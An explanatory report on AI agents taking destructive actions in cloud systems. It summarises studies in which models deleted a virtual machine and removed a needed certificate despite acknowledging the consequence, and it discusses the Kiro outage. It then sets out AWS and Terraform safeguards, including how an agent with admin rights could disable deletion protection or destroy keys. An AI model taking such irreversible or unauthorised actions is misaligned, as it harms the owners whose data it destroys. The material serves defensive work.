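*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a live cloud. The agents had access to 16,837 Azure operations, each offered as a separate tool, and had to search for the ones they needed. Ten simple tasks called for one specific action, such as labelling or deleting a particular resource. Seven harder tasks set a broader goal, such as repairing a broken application that used several services.

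GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed nine of the ten simple tasks but only one of the seven harder ones. The other three models did worse on the simple tasks and no better on the harder ones.

During the Azure tests, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues describe the deletion as irreversible and mention it as a warning about giving agents unrestricted access. The loss was presumably small, since a Terraform script built the resources for each task and could rebuild them. The scoring recorded only whether the agent completed its task, so this single example doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes.

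On the harder tasks, the agents tended to assume the most common cause of a fault without checking it, and often didn't test whether their repair had worked. They were more systematic in a simpler simulated office, where they often looked for the cause of a problem and tested the result. An agent that skips these checks on Azure seems unlikely to look for a disk's snapshots before deleting the disk. But seven tasks is a small sample, and all six models date from 2025.

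### An agent that knew the consequence

More recent models appear in Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, an experiment on how agents respond when somebody wrongly blames their work. It has 365 tasks, which follow the same pattern:

1. The agent finishes a piece of work, or takes over finished work along with records that support it. The researchers verify that the work is correct.
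2. A message or file blames that work for a later fault, without saying what to change.
3. The fact that would disprove the accusation is in a system the agent cannot reach. It should therefore leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.
4. A program replays a fixed set of events against whatever the agent leaves behind and counts how many fail.

In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error. The final check makes 60 secure connections, which all succeed if the agent keeps the certificate and all fail if it removes it. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it had no replacement and that removing the certificate would shut down secure access, then removed it anyway. Three other models kept the certificate and asked for the provider to check it.

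Across all the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. Opus 5 is newer than Sonnet 5, so a later release is not necessarily safer. In more than half of its damaging runs, Opus 5 had first cited the evidence for leaving the work alone, so an agent can evidently recognise a harmful action and still carry it out.

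These percentages don't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. Mao and colleagues designed situations in which the agent could not settle the question and could act without human confirmation. The tasks ran on files and local services, not on a live cloud. The percentages also cover all kinds of damage, including weaker security settings and misdirected data as well as deletions. Some of this damage could probably have been undone, for example by restoring the certificate.

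The researchers then tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. The first was a written rule that the agent must present new evidence that someone can check in its workspace before deleting or reversing verified work. The second was a gate in the harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools. The gate blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again. The third was the same gate, switched on only when the conversation showed signs that the agent was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence.

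| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent accepted the blame | Runs in which it damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| none | 39% | 42% |
| written rule | 17% | 13% |
| gate on destructive actions | 23% | 12% |
| gate triggered by warning signs | 19% | 11% |

The written rule prevented more than two-thirds of the damage and did almost as well as the gates. A specific written rule can therefore help a great deal, although Crane's experience with PocketOS might suggest that such rules are worthless. The agents still caused damage in about one run in eight, which is far too often for a production database.

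The rule may also look better in this experiment than it would in practice. Every accusation was false, so an agent lost nothing by refusing to change its work. Real complaints are often justified, and an agent that demanded proof each time could leave a fault in place. Mao and colleagues suggest testing justified accusations.

Changing the coding tool that runs a model can matter as much as changing the model. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27% of runs in Claude Code but 43% in OpenCode. A model that behaved well in one tool may therefore not behave as well in another.

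### What happened with Kiro

A December 2025 outage at Amazon shows how hard it can be to separate an agent's judgment from the access its owner gave it. Four unnamed people told the Financial Times that the outage interrupted an AWS system for 13 hours after Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary of the report. Amazon blamed user error.

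An AWS spokesperson confirmed to Reuters in February 2026 that a cost-management feature had failed in December. Amazon identified the feature as Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, and called the disruption "extremely limited". It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. It said the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, according to The Stack. It also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand, GeekWire reported. But a senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

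Both accounts can be true. If the newspaper's sources are right that Kiro chose to delete the environment, excessive permissions explain why the deletion succeeded but not why Kiro chose it. Deleting and recreating an environment can be a sensible repair when code can rebuild everything in it, but disastrous when it contains the only copy of a database. The published accounts don't show whether Kiro checked that the environment could be rebuilt.

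As Amazon points out, an engineer could have made the same choice, and people were deleting the wrong cloud resources long before agents existed. One outage is not enough evidence to tell whether agents do this more or less often than people. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production, which adds a second person's judgment whether an engineer or an agent makes the first mistake.

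### What a direct test would measure

None of the four studies was designed to test whether an agent checks the recovery window, the snapshots or the key before it deletes something. A direct test could use pairs of tasks that look identical until the agent investigates. In both tasks, the agent would receive an instruction to remove unused keys and find a key that looks unused. That key would protect nothing in one task, but a running server's disk would depend on it in the other.

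An agent that deleted both keys would fail, and so would one that refused to delete either, because it would be useless for the job. A good agent would check which disks and snapshots depend on each key, then delete the first key and ask about the second. The same test would work for buckets with and without versioning, or Azure vaults with and without purge protection. Testers would need to record what the agent looked up as well as what it deleted, since it could make the right choice by luck.

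There are good reasons to expect agents to get better at recognising irreversible commands. Grigorev didn't know that AWS would delete his automated backups along with the database, but an agent needs only seconds to read the page that explains this. It can also list every disk and snapshot that uses a key, a step that a person might skip late at night. In the simulated office that Esfandiarpoor and colleagues used, GPT-5 often worked out from one tool's required inputs which other tools it needed first. Tracing what depends on a key calls for a similar skill.

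Agents already give good advice some of the time. Claude Code recommended keeping Grigorev's two projects separate, and he overruled it. Models differed widely in the false-accusation experiment, which suggests that developers can train or instruct agents to behave more carefully.

### How rare is rare enough

The argument against relying on better agents is that a single mistake can destroy the only copy of a database. The session logs contain five hard-to-reverse episodes that damaged an outside system, or roughly one for every 4,115 sessions.

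If *p* is the chance of such an episode in one session and a company runs *n* sessions a year, the chance of at least one in the year is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a company that runs 5,000 sessions a year, or 20 each working day, this gives about 70%. The table also includes results for agents that make a tenth or a hundredth as many of these errors.

| Sessions a year | Rate in the logs | A tenth of that rate | A hundredth |
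|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 70% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50,000 | almost 100% | 70% | 11% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. With only five episodes, the true rate could be a third of the estimate or twice it, and the severity labels were often wrong. Some of the episodes involved damage other than deletion, and many sessions have no access to production. The formula also treats sessions as independent, but Tang and colleagues found that trouble in one session made trouble in the next more likely.

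Even so, the table shows why a large fall in the error rate may not be enough. Owners tend to give more work to agents that make fewer mistakes. If a company's agents made errors at a tenth of the rate but it ran ten times as many sessions, it would still face the same 70% chance.

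## Which safeguards hold when an agent has valid credentials

A company that runs thousands of agent sessions a year should expect one of them to send a destructive command eventually. The outcome depends on whether the credential that deletes the data can also remove the safeguard. Deletion protection will stop an agent that can delete a database but not edit its settings, while an agent that can do both can turn the protection off first.

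The safeguards below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest. Unless stated otherwise, the agent has administrator rights in the AWS account that runs production and no login for any other account.

### Rules inside the project

A written instruction to an agent never reaches the cloud provider's API, so the API cannot enforce it. In an experiment by Mao and colleagues, a specific rule prevented more than two-thirds of the damage, so such a rule is worth writing, but the agent can still break it.

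If an engineer sets `prevent_destroy` to true for a database, Terraform rejects any plan that would delete or replace it. Because Terraform rejects the whole plan, `terraform destroy` fails without deleting anything, including the server and the network.

HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* explains that Terraform keeps the `prevent_destroy` rule only in the configuration, not in the state file, so removing a database's block also removes the rule, and the next apply deletes the database. The rule is also missing if the state file lists a database that the configuration in the folder doesn't describe. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Prevent_destroy with apply*, nurhun asked how to close this gap and was told that only a policy in a system outside Terraform can guarantee that a deletion is prevented.

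Google's Terraform plug-in partly protects Cloud SQL databases from deletion with a field called `deletion_protection`, which is true by default. According to OpenFabr's copy of the documentation, Terraform won't delete the database until the state file shows the field as false, so removing the database's block from the configuration isn't enough. Google Cloud's *Deletion behaviors*, written for the plug-in's developers, recommends this default for resources that could lose data if accidentally replaced. The field doesn't block deletion through a direct API call, because it works only within Terraform.

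### Deletion protection on the resource

Deletion protection in the cloud service applies to every caller. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), the console, the command line and the API all enforce it. It also stops a Terraform destroy from deleting the database, but by then Terraform may already have deleted the server and load balancer, which would take the website down but leave its data intact.

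Editing a Cloud SQL database to turn off deletion protection takes the same permission as any other change to the database, according to Google Cloud's *Prevent deletion of an instance*, so an agent that can resize a database can also unprotect it. Deletion protection doesn't stop anyone from deleting the database's backups or the project that contains the database. It is also off by default for databases that a program creates directly through the API.

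Deletion protection is still worth having because an agent that has mistaken production for a test system gets an error instead of a success message. A setting like this would have blocked the single request that deleted PocketOS's volume, although nobody can know what the agent would have tried next.

### Taking away the permission to delete

An owner can also deny the agent permission to delete anything. On AWS, a rule that denies an action overrides any rule that allows it. But an agent with administrator credentials can usually change the permissions in its account, so the owner has to keep the rule outside that account.

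A service control policy still applies when an agent has valid credentials. A company sets the policy in its management account, the account at the head of its group of AWS accounts, and it binds even the administrators of all the other accounts. *KMS Key Protection*, a page by the security vendor Tamnoon, gives an example policy that stops anyone from disabling an encryption key or scheduling its deletion. The page suggests testing the policy by creating a key, which should work, and then trying to disable or delete it, which should fail.

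Owners may not realise that an agent can delete keys. According to AWS's *Control access to key deletion* (2026), anyone with administrator access or full access to the key service can already schedule a deletion. An owner who doesn't want to ban deletion can restrict the waiting periods a caller may choose, for example by requiring the full 30 days.

A list of banned actions stops only what is on the list. An agent that cannot delete files might still shorten the expiry period in a lifecycle rule, and cloud permissions don't govern what it does inside a database with the database's own password. A list of allowed actions is safer because AWS refuses anything the owner left off the list, but it takes longer to write and interrupts the agent more often.

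Narrow tokens apply the same limits to one credential, as Railway's token types try to do. A short lifetime helps less once the agent has the token. PocketOS's agent needed only nine seconds, so a 15-minute token would have given it enough time. However, the agent found its token in an unrelated file, and a short-lived one would probably have expired by the time the agent found it.

### Approval by one person or several

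Human approval of a plan works only if the agent cannot act without it. If the agent's own credential can delete the database, the approval requirement is only an instruction that the agent can ignore. At HelixML, Flux applies approved changes with its own credential. This is a real barrier as long as the company has also withdrawn the agent's earlier access.

AWS also offers approval by several people for logically air-gapped vaults, which keep backups in accounts that AWS owns. AWS (2025) introduced the feature so that a team of approvers could open such a vault to a clean account. AWS explains that somebody with full control of the backup account could otherwise shut the owner out of intact backups. The approvers decide who gets access to the backups, but they have no say over a request to delete the production database.

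Since 27 May 2026, each approver has also had to enter an emailed six-digit code, according to AWS (2026). An agent that has taken over one person's login therefore couldn't supply the team's approval by itself.

### Backups that nobody can delete early

AWS refuses every request to delete an immutable backup before a fixed date, whatever permissions the agent has. S3 offers this protection for files through Object Lock, and AWS Backup offers it for backups of databases, disks and buckets through Vault Lock. Both features have two modes.

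In governance mode, a user with a special permission can remove the lock or delete the data. An administrator normally has that permission, so this mode would not stop the agent assumed here. In compliance mode, nobody can delete a locked file or shorten its retention period, not even the root user, which has complete control of the account. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* adds that a program must explicitly request the override in governance mode, whereas the S3 console applies it automatically for anyone with the permission, so the console unusually gives less protection than the API.

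An owner can easily create the weaker kind of vault lock by mistake, because AWS uses governance mode unless the command that creates the lock includes a grace time. If it does, AWS uses compliance mode, but the lock can still be removed until the grace time ends. The grace time must last at least 72 hours.

A locked file can still appear deleted, because S3 accepts an ordinary delete request and adds a delete marker. Only a request to delete the locked version itself fails.

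Fixed locks also expire on files that are still in use. With a 30-day lock, a product photograph that a shop uploaded in January has no protection in October. S3's variable retention avoids this by keeping the expiry date a set period ahead for as long as a hold is on. If an agent releases a 30-day hold on 2 October, a photograph in compliance mode stays locked until 1 November. Shortening the hold first wouldn't unlock it any sooner.

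Closing the account defeats both features. AWS keeps a closed account's backups for 90 days and then deletes them, even from a locked vault. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, approvers can recover the contents of a logically air-gapped vault only during those 90 days.

### Copies the agent cannot reach

A copy in a second account also survives account closure, as long as the agent has no login there. AWS's reference design for recovering from ransomware puts backups in a recovery account with its own identities and keys, and uses service control policies to limit that account to backup work. The design restores the backups into a third account with no network connection to production, in case a backup contains the attacker's software. A small company recovering from an agent's mistake probably doesn't need the third account.

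The management account can close any other account in the group, so the agent must not have a login for it either. A copy with another provider doesn't depend on the management account, and UniSuper credited such backups with helping its recovery. But the owner then has to pay a second provider and know how to restore a working database from the copy.

The table shows whether each safeguard, by itself, prevents permanent loss in four events. Its entries apply when the deny rule is in the management account and the locked backup is in the production account and uses the production key.

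| Safeguard | Terraform destroy | Direct deletion call | Scheduled destruction of the key | Closure of the production account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | no, Terraform doesn't read it | no, the API doesn't receive it | no, the key service doesn't receive it | no, AWS doesn't receive it |
| `prevent_destroy` on the database | yes, while it is in the configuration | no, the call doesn't go through Terraform | no, it covers only the database | no, closure doesn't go through Terraform |
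| Deletion protection | yes, until somebody turns it off | yes, until somebody turns it off | no, it covers only the database | no, the database goes with the account |
| Organisation-wide deny rule | yes, AWS refuses the listed actions | yes, AWS checks the same rule | yes, if the rule lists key deletion | partly, the management account can still close it |
| Human approval of a plan | yes, if the reviewer spots the deletion | only if the agent has no deletion rights | only if the agent has no rights over keys | no, closure isn't part of a plan |
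| Approval by several people for vault access | no, it doesn't cover production | no, it doesn't cover production | no, approvers cannot replace a key | for 90 days, if the vault's key still works |
| Locked backup | yes, the backup remains | yes, the backup remains | no, the backup becomes unreadable | for 90 days, then AWS deletes it |
| Copy in another account or with another provider, under its own key | yes, the agent cannot reach it | yes, the agent cannot reach it | yes, it uses a different key | yes, it is outside the closed account |

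The first five safeguards don't protect against an agent that empties a database's tables, because the database itself still exists.

### Who holds the key to a locked backup

AWS's *Object Lock considerations* warns that a lock on a file doesn't protect the file's encryption key.

Suppose a company locks its backups for 365 days and encrypts them with a key in the production account. An agent in that account cannot delete the backups, but it can schedule the key's deletion with the minimum wait. Once the key is deleted, nobody can read the backups, and the company must pay to store them for almost a year until the lock expires.

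Keeping the encryption key in an account where the agent has no login prevents the agent from deleting it. By default, a logically air-gapped vault uses a key that AWS owns, which AWS presents as protection against accidental and malicious key deletion.

Some companies can't use the default because industry rules require them to control their own keys, as AWS noted when it added support for customer-managed keys. For production systems, AWS recommends using a customer-managed key from another account, in a second organisation set aside for recovery. Nobody can change a vault's key after creating the vault.

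Separate keys also make copying harder. The copying service needs permission to use the keys at both ends, and AWS says that missing permissions are among the most common causes of failed copies. According to AWS's *Primary backups to logically air-gapped vaults*, customers cannot copy databases encrypted with the default RDS key to a logically air-gapped vault. An owner who wants to use the vault for an encrypted database therefore needs to encrypt the original with a customer-managed key, which is the kind an agent can destroy. The copy remains safe if the vault has its own key.

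### What the safeguards cost

The most expensive mistake with a compliance lock is setting too long a retention period. In *job retention forever in compliance vault lock*, a question on AWS's forum, a customer had accidentally put a backup with "forever" retention in a locked vault. Once the grace time had passed, the only way to remove it was to close the account. A maximum retention period on the vault would have rejected the backup job. It would also stop an agent with permission to create backups from running up storage charges that nobody can cancel.

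DoiT, a cloud consultancy, describes the same problem with a bucket. The owner has to move everything else to a new account, which can take months, and then close the old one. DoiT suggests an organisation-wide rule against turning on Object Lock, but that would also block governance mode. A company that has to erase somebody's personal data also can't remove it from a locked backup before the lock expires.

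Vault Lock is free, but customers pay to store the backups. For a 50 GB database, 35 full nightly copies take up 1,750 GB. If only 1 GB changes each day and the service stores just the changes after the first full copy, the total is 84 GB. At an assumed price of 10 cents per gigabyte a month, the full copies cost $175 a month and the incremental backups about $8. Logically air-gapped vaults used to accept only copies of existing backups, so customers paid for both. AWS (2025) now lets customers back up directly to the vault, though not from another account or region.

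Other safeguards slow people down. If a database has `prevent_destroy` set, an engineer must edit that rule before tearing down the project or making any change that requires replacing the database. HashiCorp recommends using it sparingly for this reason. That advice suits test systems better than a database that holds the only copy of a company's orders.

Approvals also lose value when people give them too often. If a reviewer receives 40 plans a week and one a year is dangerous, they see about 2,000 harmless plans for each dangerous one. AWS's vault approvals are unlikely to become routine, because companies rarely need to recover a vault. A more likely problem is that an approver has left the company, so the code goes to an abandoned mailbox. A yearly practice recovery would reveal this.

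### A configuration for a small company

Suppose a company runs a booking service with one 50 GB database on RDS, one S3 bucket of documents and one customer-managed key that encrypts both. Its agent works in the production account every day. The company also has a management account, used only for rules and billing, and a backup account. The agent has no login for either.

1. In the production account, the owner turns on deletion protection for the database and versioning for the bucket. The agent's role can change resources but not delete databases, buckets, file versions or keys. It also cannot edit permissions or lifecycle rules.
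2. In the management account, a service control policy stops anyone from disabling or deleting keys in the other two accounts.
3. At 2 a.m. every night, AWS Backup backs up the database and the bucket and copies both backups to a vault in the backup account, under a key that belongs to that account.
4. The vault has a compliance lock with a minimum retention of 35 days and a maximum of 90. The owner sets a grace time of 14 days and tests a full restore before it ends. Each nightly copy lasts 35 days.
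5. Every Sunday, a scheduled job sends an encrypted export to another provider. The owner keeps that export's password offline.

If the agent runs `terraform destroy` with its normal role, AWS blocks deletion of the database, the files and the key. Terraform may still delete servers, which the company can rebuild from code. If the agent finds an administrator's credential, much as PocketOS's agent found a token, it could turn off deletion protection and delete the database along with its local backups, but the copies in the vault would survive.

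The company could still lose recent bookings. If backups start every *T* hours and take *c* hours to reach the vault, the worst loss is *T* + *c* hours. For a nightly backup that starts at 2 a.m. and takes an hour to copy, that is 25 hours, which happens if the agent deletes everything just before 3 a.m., when the last finished copy dates from 2 a.m. the day before. For a deletion at a random time, the average loss is *T*/2 + *c*, or 13 hours in this example.

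| Event | Loss that remains possible |
|---|---|
| an agent deletes the database with a stray administrator credential | up to 25 hours of bookings |
| somebody closes the production account and nobody reopens it within 90 days | up to 25 hours of bookings |
| somebody closes all three accounts and nobody reopens them | just over a week of bookings and documents |
| an agent corrupts old bookings and nobody notices for more than 35 days | the correct versions, unless an older export survives |

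The owner can reduce the first two losses by backing up more often. A backup every six hours cuts the worst case to seven hours and the average to four, but quadruples the number of copies to store. Keeping one backup a month for the full 90 days would help with the last row. A read replica would lose almost nothing if the original database disappeared, but it would copy an agent's mistaken edits within seconds.
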